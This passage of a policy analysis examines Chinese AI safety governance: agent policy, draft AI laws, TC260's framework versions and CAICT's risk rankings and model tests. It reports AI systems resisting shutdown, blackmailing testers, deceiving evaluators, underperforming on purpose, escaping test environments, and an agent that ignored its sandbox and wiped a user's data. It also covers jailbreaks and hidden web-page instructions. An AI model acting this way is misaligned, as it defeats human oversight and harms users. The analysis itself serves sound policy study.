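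These are all tasks for the government, so the clause gives developers no new duties. AI Safety in China notes that the article is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes general state action, and that it does not address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The article is useful for frontier safety mainly because an agency that wants to monitor severe risks can now cite a law that supports monitoring.

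On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy document on AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. English accounts differ on its status. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "implementation guidelines", while Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) refers to both guidelines and "rules". Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as "high-level opinions" that prepare for later regulation.

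Trivium's description is the most accurate. The Chinese title calls the document 实施意见, "implementation opinions", which agencies use to set policy and direct officials' work. Agencies normally issue departmental rules as numbered orders, as they did with the 2023 Measures, and penalize companies that break them. Opinions ordinarily carry no penalties of their own, but companies will still take notice because the same three agencies control filing, investment and industrial policy.

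The opinions are partly economic in purpose. According to Xinhua, they are meant to carry out the State Council's "AI plus" programme, which spreads AI through the economy, and to encourage the orderly growth of agents. The security worries behind them were mostly practical. Earlier in 2026 an agent called OpenClaw had spread rapidly in China, and the national computer emergency response centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. AI Safety in China also reported warnings about malicious plug-ins and about agents that misunderstand what users want.

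Some protections against these everyday failures would also help with loss of control. People have a better chance of stopping a system that is pursuing the wrong goal if users keep the final decision and developers can intervene in an agent's work, block an action and recover from any damage. These principles would bind developers only if a departmental rule or mandatory standard specified which actions need approval and how quickly an agent must stop. TC260's study of agents proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. AI Safety in China predicts that a basic security framework will come first.

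The CAC can write binding rules quickly. It published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025 and issued the final version in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The agency also showed that it listens to industry. The draft required a human to take over a conversation in dangerous situations, such as when a user talks about suicide, but the final rule asks for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC could soften a future rule on stopping agents in the same way, since constant human supervision is expensive.

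### The drafts of an AI law

A general AI law could cover the models that the 2023 Measures exempt. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans from the National People's Congress were vaguer, and by late 2025 AI Safety in China judged that the law was not an urgent priority. However, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a policy briefing, the State Council's 2026 legislative work plan called for faster progress on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The plan listed this alongside legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses of AI, so the result could be several separate laws.

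Three groups of legal scholars have written their own drafts of an AI law. None of the drafts has official standing, but some of the scholars advise on policy, and legislators would probably start from these drafts if they decided to pursue a law.

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) leads the group that has revised its Model Law most often. In early 2026 CASS published an outline of version 4.0 with ten main changes. One addresses the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. Developers would have to monitor and assess these risks and take technical measures against catastrophes that begin with a loss of control or a chain of failures. Another change extends the requirements to agents.

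A second group, at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), published its draft in 2024. In a 2026 article, it argued that as AI becomes more capable, its risks change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and it named misuse and loss of control among them. The group wants technical standards, early warning, emergency procedures and clear responsibility for extreme risks. AI Safety in China notes that the two groups increasingly share people as well as ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it appears.

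Scholars at Nanjing University took another approach in April 2026 with a draft AI Basic Law. It is only 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others, and leaves the details to later regulations. The lead author, Chen Kun, has proposed adding separate laws on risk, innovation and state use of AI. The draft would ban uses of AI that harm national security or support terrorism. It would also treat systems as high-risk if they can mobilise society, spread content on a large scale or make automated decisions, among other abilities. Those criteria are closer to the CAC's existing concerns than to tests for dangerous scientific knowledge.

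In an academic journal essay, Zhou Hui made his most far-reaching proposal, a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He cited leading scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse, and sees it as a further step after a general AI law.

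This would go well beyond current rules. Under the 2023 Measures, regulators can order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The power Zhou proposes would also apply to a training run, or to a model that only the company's engineers use. The cabinet, which can direct all the ministries, would make the decision, so the content regulator and the industry ministry would not argue during an emergency over which of them was responsible for a runaway agent.

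### The case against a single law

Opponents of a general AI law have also published in state media. In two articles in April 2026, they argued that "conditions are not ripe" for a unified law, and that a systematic one was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. Zhou himself concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a law is needed now.

Experience over the past few years partly supports the opponents. The Measures were written in 2023 with chatbots in mind, and three years later ministries were writing policy for agents that operate other software. Amending a national law for each such change would be slow. The CAC finished the companion rules about four months after publishing the draft, and TC260 could add weapons questions and a stricter pass mark to the safety test without a new law.

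Zhou replies that the existing mixture of principles, sector rules and low-level regulations is fragmented, poorly enforced and unclear about who is in charge. He also rejects developing AI first and regulating it later, because AI's risks affect whole systems. His argument is strongest for unreleased models, which the filing process was not designed to cover, and for emergencies that involve several ministries. It is weaker for ordinary consumer services, where the CAC already exercises ample authority.

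Rigidity is a good reason to keep pass rates and lists of dangerous abilities out of a statute, but not to leave out an emergency power, which only has to specify who may act and under what conditions. The Nanjing draft suggests that a short law could do this and leave the technical details to the ministries. The harder problem for Zhou's safety valve is that the State Council could suspend a dangerous project only if it knew about it. A company that keeps its most capable model for internal use currently has no duty under the Measures to test it for such dangers or to report what it finds.

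## The national AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

In September 2024 the standards committee TC260 proposed that China register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". The wording did not limit registration to services open to the public, so it could have covered the models that companies keep for their own engineers. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and the CAC's filing process still depends on whether the public can use a service.

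The proposal appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and measures against them. Under the CAC's guidance, TC260 issued version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during China's Cybersecurity Week. All three have an official English translation. Comparing these revisions of the same document shows how the official account of frontier risk has changed.

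### Inherent, application and derivative risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides 26 risks into two classes. Inherent risks, such as biased training data or a model whose reasoning nobody can trace, come from the technology itself. Application risks, such as a phishing campaign or a wrong decision by a medical system, come from its use.

Version 2.0 added a third class of risk, derivative risks, which covers AI's wider effects on society and the environment. These include job losses, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to version 1.0, but the 2024 text of that version has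 only two.

The English contents page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates the same Chinese word, 衍生, as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. Specialists also use the terms loosely. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026) reports a talk in which Hu Xia, a leading scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the use of agents for attacks a derivative risk. The framework classifies such misuse as an application risk.

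TC260 pairs risks with countermeasures, so the class of a risk affects who is likely to deal with it. In practice, developers mainly handle faults in the model, while a hospital or bank that uses the model is more involved in handling application risks. Governments largely handle derivative risks such as unemployment.

### Where each version puts the main dangers

| Danger | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
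|---|---|---|---|
| Content risk | Inherent, through improper training data; also the first application risk | Application | Inherent, where bad data or injected instructions lead to illegal output; deliberate misuse belongs to application |
| Cyber misuse | Application, in two entries | Application, as in 1.0 | Application, with its own group of three entries |
| CBRN misuse | Application, under real-world risks | Application, with a fuller explanation | Belongs to application, the class for misuse and malicious use |
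| Loss of control | Application, as the last of the ethical risks | Derivative; also the subject of a new principle | Inherent (model behaviour), application (autonomous cyberattacks) and derivative (escape from human control); the principle remains |

Content risk is prominent in version 1.0, where TC260 links AI-generated material to threats to national security and "ideological security". A separate entry covers "cognitive warfare", in which an attacker uses AI to spread propaganda and shape public values. In 3.0, TC260 also discusses content in relation to alignment, explaining that false or biased training data can disturb the alignment of a model's values and may even lead the model to produce illegal information. For TC260, alignment includes obeying Chinese content law as well as following safety rules.

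Commentators often treat weapons misuse as a 2025 addition to the framework. Sheehan and Singer list it among the changes that made 2.0 a "significant evolution in risks covered". They also quote cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing, who credits 2.0 with bringing existential risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, into policy.

Version 1.0 already covered weapons misuse. TC260 wrote in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the ability non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It proposed that developers exclude sensitive weapons data from training and get better at tracing what customers use their systems for. Sheehan and Singer quote the sentence on excluding data from 2.0, but it appears almost word for word in 1.0.

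The 2025 drafters did explain the danger better. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes their explanation that broad training datasets may contain basic knowledge about these weapons, and that some systems also have retrieval tools, which let a model look up documents while it answers. Extremists or terrorists could exploit both. Retrieval weakens the older remedy, because removing a paper on nerve agents from the training data achieves little if the model can find the paper online.

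Cyber misuse appears twice in version 1.0, once as the automation of ordinary attacks and once as the design of "cyber weapons" that find and exploit flaws in many targets. To address automated attacks, TC260 proposed protecting the model from interference and tampering. This was a poor choice because it doesn't help victims when a criminal uses a model that is working properly.

The cyber entries in 3.0 are much closer to what current models can do. An attacker can direct a complex operation in everyday language, and defences that rely on fixed rules may fail against attacks that adapt. TC260 also says that uneven AI development upsets the balance of capabilities in cyberspace, so rivalry between states is part of the risk. In the last of the three entries, an agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack another system and carry out the attack by itself.

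### Loss of control in 1.0 and 2.0

Loss of control was the last of the 26 risks in version 1.0, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. TC260 described a future AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, calls this China's first explicit scenario of the kind. But TC260 had mentioned self-replication seven months before version 1.0, in its safety requirements for chatbots.

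A table at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk with technical measures. The only measure it lists for loss of control is emergency controls on AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health. These controls would help a power company switch off a faulty system, but they would help much less with a model that copied itself out of its developer's research servers, a case the measure does not mention.

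Version 2.0 keeps nearly the whole scenario and adds that AI might first make a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence. It also adds a fifth governance principle, 可信应用、防范失控, which The Straits Times translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first. Under the appendix, developers should build in a way for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

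The phrase "loss of control" can mislead readers of the English text. The 2.0 entry on weapons is titled "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", but the phrase there refers to terrorists obtaining dangerous knowledge, while the AI does exactly what its user asks.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called version 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In a commentary on the CAC's website, which Jiang summarises, he argued that the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He also thought the new section on derivative risks went beyond familiar subjects such as "harmful content" to cover social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival.

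The regulator's decision to publish this reading gives it some weight. But Wang's laboratory works on frontier safety, so he had reason to emphasise the subject. The change also looks smaller than he suggests, because version 1.0 already included self-replication and a struggle with humans for control in 2024. The substantial additions were a principle that officials can cite and some means of stopping a system.

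Sheehan and Singer are more cautious. They see a real attempt to consider large-scale risks in advance, but they expect binding rules to remain focused first on political content and think China still gives development more weight than risk. The framework's stated aims support their view on development. In 1.0, TC260 wanted to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and in 3.0 it still calls innovation and development the first priority (第一要务), while describing preventing risk as the starting point and goal of governance.

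### Deception and self-improvement in 3.0

By September 2026, the drafters treated part of the scenario as already under way. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 says AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better one, which then does the same. TC260 says people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what they can foresee and control.

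The general statement of principles adds a commitment to study agreed norms (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The word "catastrophic" does not appear in 1.0. The commitment is modest, since it binds China only to research and does not define a catastrophe or specify who should agree to the norms. Another principle adds dangers to human survival and development to the risks that call for timely action, which in 1.0 covered only dangers to individual rights, the public interest and national security.

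The most important change for frontier risk is an entry under inherent model risks called 行为偏离预期, "behaviour that departs from expectations". To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security protections. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

A box beside the entry refers to industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, did worse in tests on purpose, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, interrupt it and trust its safety test results. In this passage "controllable" clearly refers to human oversight.

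The 2026 entry describes behaviour that a laboratory can test for, whereas the 2024 warning that AI might one day become self-aware gave developers little to act on. Testers can order a model to stop and see whether it does, or compare its performance with and without signs that it is being evaluated. Neither test depends on whether the model is conscious. The entry sets no threshold, so a developer who found some deception would still have to decide how much was too much.

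TC260 kept escape from human control as an example of a derivative risk and also put autonomous cyberattacks under application risks, so loss of control now falls under more than one class. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment and attacks an outside company's server. The incident is an inherent risk because the model behaved unexpectedly, and an application risk because an agent carried out a cyberattack. If nobody can stop the model, the incident is also a derivative risk. This overlap makes the framework less likely to omit a danger, but the developer and the company running the agent could each argue that the other should have prevented the incident.

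The entries in 3.0 on self-replication, the seizure of outside resources and weapons misuse date from 1.0, and the principle on loss of control dates from 2.0. The entries on deception of evaluators and autonomous cyberattacks probably date from 2026. Deception of evaluators has no counterpart in 1.0, and Jiang, SESEC, and Sheehan and Singer mention neither risk in their accounts of 2.0. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the separate headings for agents and for embodied AI (robots and other machines that act physically) as a structural change, because what an agent does online can now affect the physical world.

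### Everyday failures of agents

Most of the material on agents in 3.0 concerns more ordinary failures. An agent may have excessive permissions, misunderstand what its user wants, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or keep false information in its memory. TC260 uses 失控 ("loss of control") for some of these failures too. It uses the term in the fifth principle for agents that misbehave, and again for a single robot whose malfunction spreads to others in a warehouse or on a production line.

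Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, said at the 2026 computing congress that 李 covered that one of his students had told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky work. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. The more alarming cases in version 3.0 begin the same way as this accident, with an agent ignoring a boundary while pursuing its task.

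Specialists at the congress had different ideas about the source of the danger. Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, said that from a security point of view he never worries about how bad an agent is. He considers agents clever but naive, and easy for an attacker to mislead through their databases and tools. One speaker proposed four limits closer to the preface of 3.0: an AI should not rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, expand its own resources or widen its own permissions.

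The two views call for different tests. If Wei is right, developers should concentrate on testing against outside attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Testing whether a model deceives evaluators, as the other entry describes, requires a scenario with no attacker, in which the model has a reason to mislead the testers. Version 3.0 lists manipulated agents under application risks and deceptive models under inherent risks.

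### Export controls, closed models and other risks

The framework has classified foreign export controls as an inherent risk since version 1.0. Under supply chain security, TC260 objected that "certain countries" use technology barriers and export restrictions to maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain. The 3.0 entry refers to technological monopolies and export controls that could cut off chips, software, tools and services. Foreign trade policy is not a property of AI systems themselves, and its place in this category reflects the use of "controllable" to mean domestically supplied.

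In version 1.0, TC260 also told developers who supply models and algorithms abroad to comply with export control requirements, so its objection does not extend to export controls in general. Its remedies for supply problems included open-source release, more varied suppliers and joint development of AI chips, frameworks and software.

Version 3.0 also lists opaque closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, as a risk. TC260 complains that these developers design the safety mechanisms on their own, that outsiders have difficulty auditing the rules, and that users cannot adjust them. The criticism is convenient for China, whose developers have promoted open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them, as The Straits Times reports. It is also partly correct, since outside researchers usually see only as much of a closed model as its developer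 allows.

In the same entry, TC260 acknowledges that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that the developer cannot repair every copy after release. In 2.0, the drafters warned that open-source models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'" but proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. TC260 goes further in 3.0 by treating the removal of safeguards as a weakness of open models in general, whether or not the original model had a flaw.

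The framework also covers many risks that have little to do with frontier models. The derivative class in version 2.0 includes falling demand for traditional labour, disorderly construction of data centres that uses up electricity, land and water, and users' emotional dependence on human-like products. It also includes the risk that people who rely on AI will lose the capacity for independent study and research. Version 3.0 adds flaws in synthetic data, the machine-made text or images that developers use for training, because careless training on this data can amplify old errors and make models perform worse.

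The framework's list of risks is so long that a ministry can claim to be implementing it while working only on jobs, chips or emotional dependence. These problems are real, and some affect far more people today than deceptive models do, but a regulator with a limited budget can't tell from a long list which danger to examine first.

### How officials grade a risk

In version 2.0, TC260 introduced a scheme for grading the risks of using AI, which could help set priorities. Version 1.0 had proposed grading the AI systems themselves. The newer scheme grades risks by use scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. It has five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. In version 3.0, TC260 kept the three factors and called on regulators and companies to match their countermeasures to the grade.

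Consider a hypothetical agent at an electricity company, which is an illustration and not a case from the framework:

1. **Use scenario:** the agent operates switches on the power grid, where a mistake could cut off hospitals and water pumps. This raises the risk.
2. **Level of intelligence:** it plans repairs and carries them out in many steps without asking an engineer. This raises the risk further.
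3. **Scale of use:** it runs the network of a whole province, so one error could affect millions of people.

All three factors are high, so an assessor might reasonably choose "major" or "extremely serious". If the company instead used the same model to draft repair notices for one depot, and an employee checked each notice, the scenario would be harmless and the scale tiny. The grade would probably be "low", even though the model would be just as capable.

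Grading by use makes sense for power grids, banks and hospitals, where the setting largely determines how much damage a mistake can do. It works less well for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. If a developer gave 50 of its own researchers an unreleased model with expert knowledge of pathogens, the level of intelligence would be very high, but the scale would be very small, and an assessor might regard an office as a safe setting. Yet a single malicious employee could cause a catastrophe, and if the model escaped, its use would not remain at a small scale.

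The result depends on how the assessor combines the factors. If the highest factor determines the grade, the pathogen model ranks near the top. If the assessor averages the factors, the model may rank in the middle, below a harmless shopping assistant that is popular and fairly capable. Averaging causes a similar problem in the filing test for chatbots.

Sheehan and Singer describe the grading scheme as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 intends sector regulators to adapt it, so a health regulator could set one standard for diagnosis and a financial regulator another for lending. A general-purpose model that could help with weapons has no obvious sector, so its developer may not know which regulator should grade it.

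### Who drafts the framework and who has to follow it

Different bodies led the drafting of versions 2.0 and 3.0. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the work on 2.0, and the acknowledgements list leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. For 3.0, TC260 turned to the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, along with research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). All three lead bodies belong to the CAC's system. The document therefore combines broad technical advice with the content regulator's priorities, and its guiding principle for 2026 repeats the line on secure and controllable AI from Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech.

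Sheehan and Singer considered whether 2.0 was mainly diplomacy and concluded that its main readers were Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The English translation and several references to international cooperation suggest a foreign audience, but TC260 released 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and China presented a different initiative at the United Nations a week later. The choice of Cybersecurity Week for 3.0 fits their conclusion, although the drafters also want to make full use of the World AI Cooperation Organization in building a global framework.

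Wen Yuheng expects companies to pay attention to the framework although it is voluntary. In the state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he calls 3.0 a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. He also thinks companies can win users' trust by adopting its recommendations. The interviewer describes 3.0 as setting red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Because the framework is voluntary, regulators can enforce these red lines only if another rule lets them punish the same conduct.

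Officials also differ somewhat in emphasis when they describe testing. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes staff from both lead drafting bodies. Li Yangchun of the Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. Wang Zhiwei of the support centre is more critical and says China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

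Wang's list is useful because he is an official naming gaps in his own field. It also shows that testing is far from covering the new entries on model behaviour. If routine tests of guardrails are still missing, tests for models that hide their abilities are probably further off, because testers must allow for the model misleading them.

### From the framework to standards

TC260 has already turned parts of the framework into standards, such as those on labelling AI-generated content. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry associations could bring together users and security companies to write group standards, some of which might later become industry or national standards.

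Frontier risks have moved from the framework into standards much more slowly than labelling has. TC260 described weapons misuse in September 2024. The national safety standard for generative AI services came out seven months later, on 25 April 2025, according to CSET, but did not include it. A risk can therefore appear in the framework without being included in the tests companies must pass.

TC260's new working group on AI safety is in a better position to write such tests. Its leaders come from bodies including Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Wang Yingchun and Hu Xia also work, and CNCERT, which organised the drafting of 2.0. The group therefore includes people who know how to test advanced models and people who know how the CAC's system turns advice into requirements.

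The 3.0 entry on unexpected behaviour gives the working group a definite starting point. A standard could specify how to test for evasion of shutdown, how many attempts testers should make and what result should delay a release. The nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents, the longest of the three in 3.0, suggests that agents will be an early subject. Standards on agents' permissions and tools would probably be easier to agree on than standards on deception, because companies already lose data through faults in these areas and want to fix them. Deception is harder to measure, and a developer that finds it may have to hold back a product when competitors are already selling similar ones.

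## The industry ministry's think tank and its ranking of risks

In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, proposed a way to decide which AI risks to deal with first. Under this method, a chatbot that leaks data is a medium priority, and a self-aware AI that escapes human control is medium-low.

### A think tank that also tests models

CAICT has influence because it advises the ministry, tests models, helps write standards and keeps a database of AI vulnerabilities, though it cannot approve or ban a model. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT expert Wei Kai is a vice-chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety. CAICT also runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) and organised the alliance's voluntary safety commitments for companies. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*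 (2025). The same people can therefore describe a risk in a report, write a test for it, persuade companies to take the test and later help turn the test into a standard.

This closeness to industry affects which risks CAICT studies. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (CAICT, 2026), a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, a bank, two telecoms operators and a coal research institute. It describes a worldwide move away from "macro" risks towards risks that stop businesses from using AI, and devotes a chapter to finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecommunications.

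CAICT was nevertheless early to consider more advanced AI. Its 2021 white paper, which CSET translated as *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, recommended caution in AGI research more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. *人工智能风险治理报告* (CAICT, 2024) gave companies a procedure for identifying, assessing and responding to risks. The November 2025 report added a ranking of risks by priority.

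### What CAICT calls a frontier risk

The November report has a separate heading for "frontier risks" in the model itself, under which AI Safety in China found two kinds. One is "alignment resistance", in which a model resists the training meant to align it. The other is self-awareness, which CAICT illustrates with a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language.

The example is weak evidence of consciousness. For decades, computers have exchanged data in formats that people can't read, without being self-aware. An unreadable conversation between agents is still a safety problem, whether or not the agents are conscious, because nobody can supervise what they agree to do.

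CAICT's category is also much narrower than frontier risk in the usual sense. The report covers cyber misuse elsewhere and does not discuss CBRN weapons.

Other findings in the report concern content and reliability. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) highlights a test that CAICT and Ant Group ran on DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Sensitive material appeared in 6% of the reasoning, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". Another Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to elicit it.

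The R1 finding could create a conflict between controlling content and detecting deception. CAICT's January report recommends reading a model's reasoning to catch deception. If developers respond to the content problem by training models to keep sensitive content out of their written reasoning, the models may learn to leave out other things too, and inspectors would lose some of their best evidence.

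CAICT itself notes that foreign safety tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values.

### Ranking three risks

CAICT ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. It gives high priority to severe and likely risks that already occur in current systems, but provides no examples of them. Low priority can go to applications still at the proof-of-concept stage, or to risks that have not yet reached the physical world.

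The first two rows below are CAICT's own cases, as AI Safety in China summarises them. The third is an illustration, using the extremist who asks a chatbot for help growing a pathogen.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot service in certain industries leaks data | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| AGI becomes self-aware and escapes human control | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |
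| A chatbot helps a novice grow a pathogen | Very high | Low in any one year, but very uncertain | Fairly high | Medium (illustration) |

The pathogen risk is very severe because an epidemic could kill far more people than a data leak could harm. The technology is fairly mature, since capable chatbots are already on sale, although a novice would also need laboratory skills that a chatbot may not be able to teach. Few people want to start an epidemic, so the likelihood in any one year is probably low. That rules out the top class, which CAICT reserves for risks that are both severe and likely. The risk should still rank above self-aware AI because the technology is more mature, so "medium" is the natural grade, the same as for the leaky chatbot.

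### Why a catastrophe can rank below a data leak

The first two rows show how little severity affects the ranking. Runaway AI would do far more harm than a leak, yet it ranks lower because it scores lower on likelihood and maturity. Those two variables also overlap. Self-aware AI seems unlikely soon mainly because the technology is immature, so the method marks the risk down twice for much the same reason.

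This can affect a ranking. Suppose a company leaks data every year at a cost of 10 million yuan, while a catastrophe that would cost a trillion yuan has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year. The catastrophe is far less likely than the leak, but its average annual cost is a billion yuan, a hundred times as much.

The likelihood of a disaster also depends on the period assessed. A disaster with a 1% chance each year will probably not happen during an official's time in a post, but it has an 18% chance of happening within twenty years. Successive assessors who looked only at the near term would each call it unlikely.

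The near term may also be too short a time to prepare. About twenty months passed between TC260's first safety requirements for chatbots and the day the national standard took effect, even though its drafters already knew how to test for banned content. Tests for loss of control are harder to write. If officials wait until the danger looks likely, a standard for loss of control could take effect after the systems it covers already exist.

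There is still a good case for CAICT's choice. A priority list is for deciding what to work on now, and people can do much more about leaks than about a self-aware machine. Engineers know how to restrict access to a database, but nobody has an agreed method for controlling such a machine. Ranking by likelihood also keeps the list manageable. Anyone can invent a scenario in which everybody dies, and a ministry that ranked by severity alone would have to put every such scenario first. CAICT did not dismiss the risk of a self-aware machine, and it called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI becomes more capable.

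That defence works for self-awareness, but much less well for loss of control, which CAICT treats the same way. A model doesn't need to be conscious to resist its operators. CAICT's January report cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials, despite being told to allow it, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. Both results come from artificial scenarios and are far from a real escape, but laboratories can measure this behaviour in existing models. TC260 later listed similar behaviour among the inherent risks in version 3.0 of its framework.

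In the closing pages of the January report, CAICT says that AI will not surpass human intelligence or become self-aware until the distant future. It expects the main safety concern in the short and medium term to be the origin and authenticity of AI-generated content. If CAICT had ranked resistance to shutdown separately from self-awareness, it would have had good reason to give resistance to shutdown the higher priority.

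### Why weapons are missing

AI Safety in China found the absence of CBRN from the November report surprising, since Yu Xiaohui had publicly stressed these risks. CAICT's staff were aware of the subject. TC260 had included weapons misuse in its framework since 2024, and two CAICT employees, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, are among those credited in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which also covers weapons misuse.

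On 27 November, three days after CAICT's report, the central government's State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control. It described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and weapons uses, as "increasingly prominent". Its sections on nuclear and biological weapons did not mention AI.

CAICT may have left weapons to other agencies because its ministry is responsible for industry and telecommunications. That would be understandable, but the companies that build chatbots are among the ministry's main concerns, and those companies would have to install safeguards.

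The January report suggests a second explanation. In it, CAICT cites biological and chemical weapons, along with job losses from AI, as examples of events whose probability is hard to calculate. A method that needs a likelihood can't easily handle such risks, so an assessor may leave them out or enter "low", even though an unknown likelihood is very different from a low one when the harm could be an epidemic.

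### Testing 15 coding models

CAICT took cyber misuse more seriously and tested for it. In July 2025 it released an evaluation of 15 open-source coding models, and published the full results with the November report. According to ChinAI, nine of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu AI's GLM family and two from DeepSeek.

The testers gave the models three kinds of task:

- **Text to code:** the model writes a program from a description.
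- **Code to code:** it rewrites an existing program.
- **Code to text:** it explains what a program does.

The tests covered malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as a model agreeing to produce malware. CAICT's coding test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. It combines fragments of real open-source projects with 13 methods of getting a model to accept a malicious request.

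One model received the best grade, "controllable risk". Three were rated low risk, nine medium and two high.

Writing code from a description was the most dangerous task. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used more advanced methods to get around the safeguards. In the rewriting tasks, they resisted 53.7% of malicious requests. CAICT also found errors in the explanations of code, but considered them less open to misuse.

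CAICT warned that such models could make large cyberattacks possible without a human operator. Its figures are good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but weaker evidence of how much damage an attacker could do, because working code is only part of a successful break-in and a novice can also find ready-made tools online. The refusal rates may overstate how safe the models are, since anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to refuse less.

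Cyber misuse seems to belong in the top class under CAICT's method, because the harm can be severe, the models often comply, and the technology is already in use. But a model with a high-risk grade could still pass the safety test for the CAC's filing process, because help with cyberattacks is not one of the 31 risks in that test.

ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but a bank choosing a coding model can't find out which two to avoid.

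The tests also no longer reflect what these companies' models can do. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards and security were mixed.

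### The benchmark from 2024 to 2026

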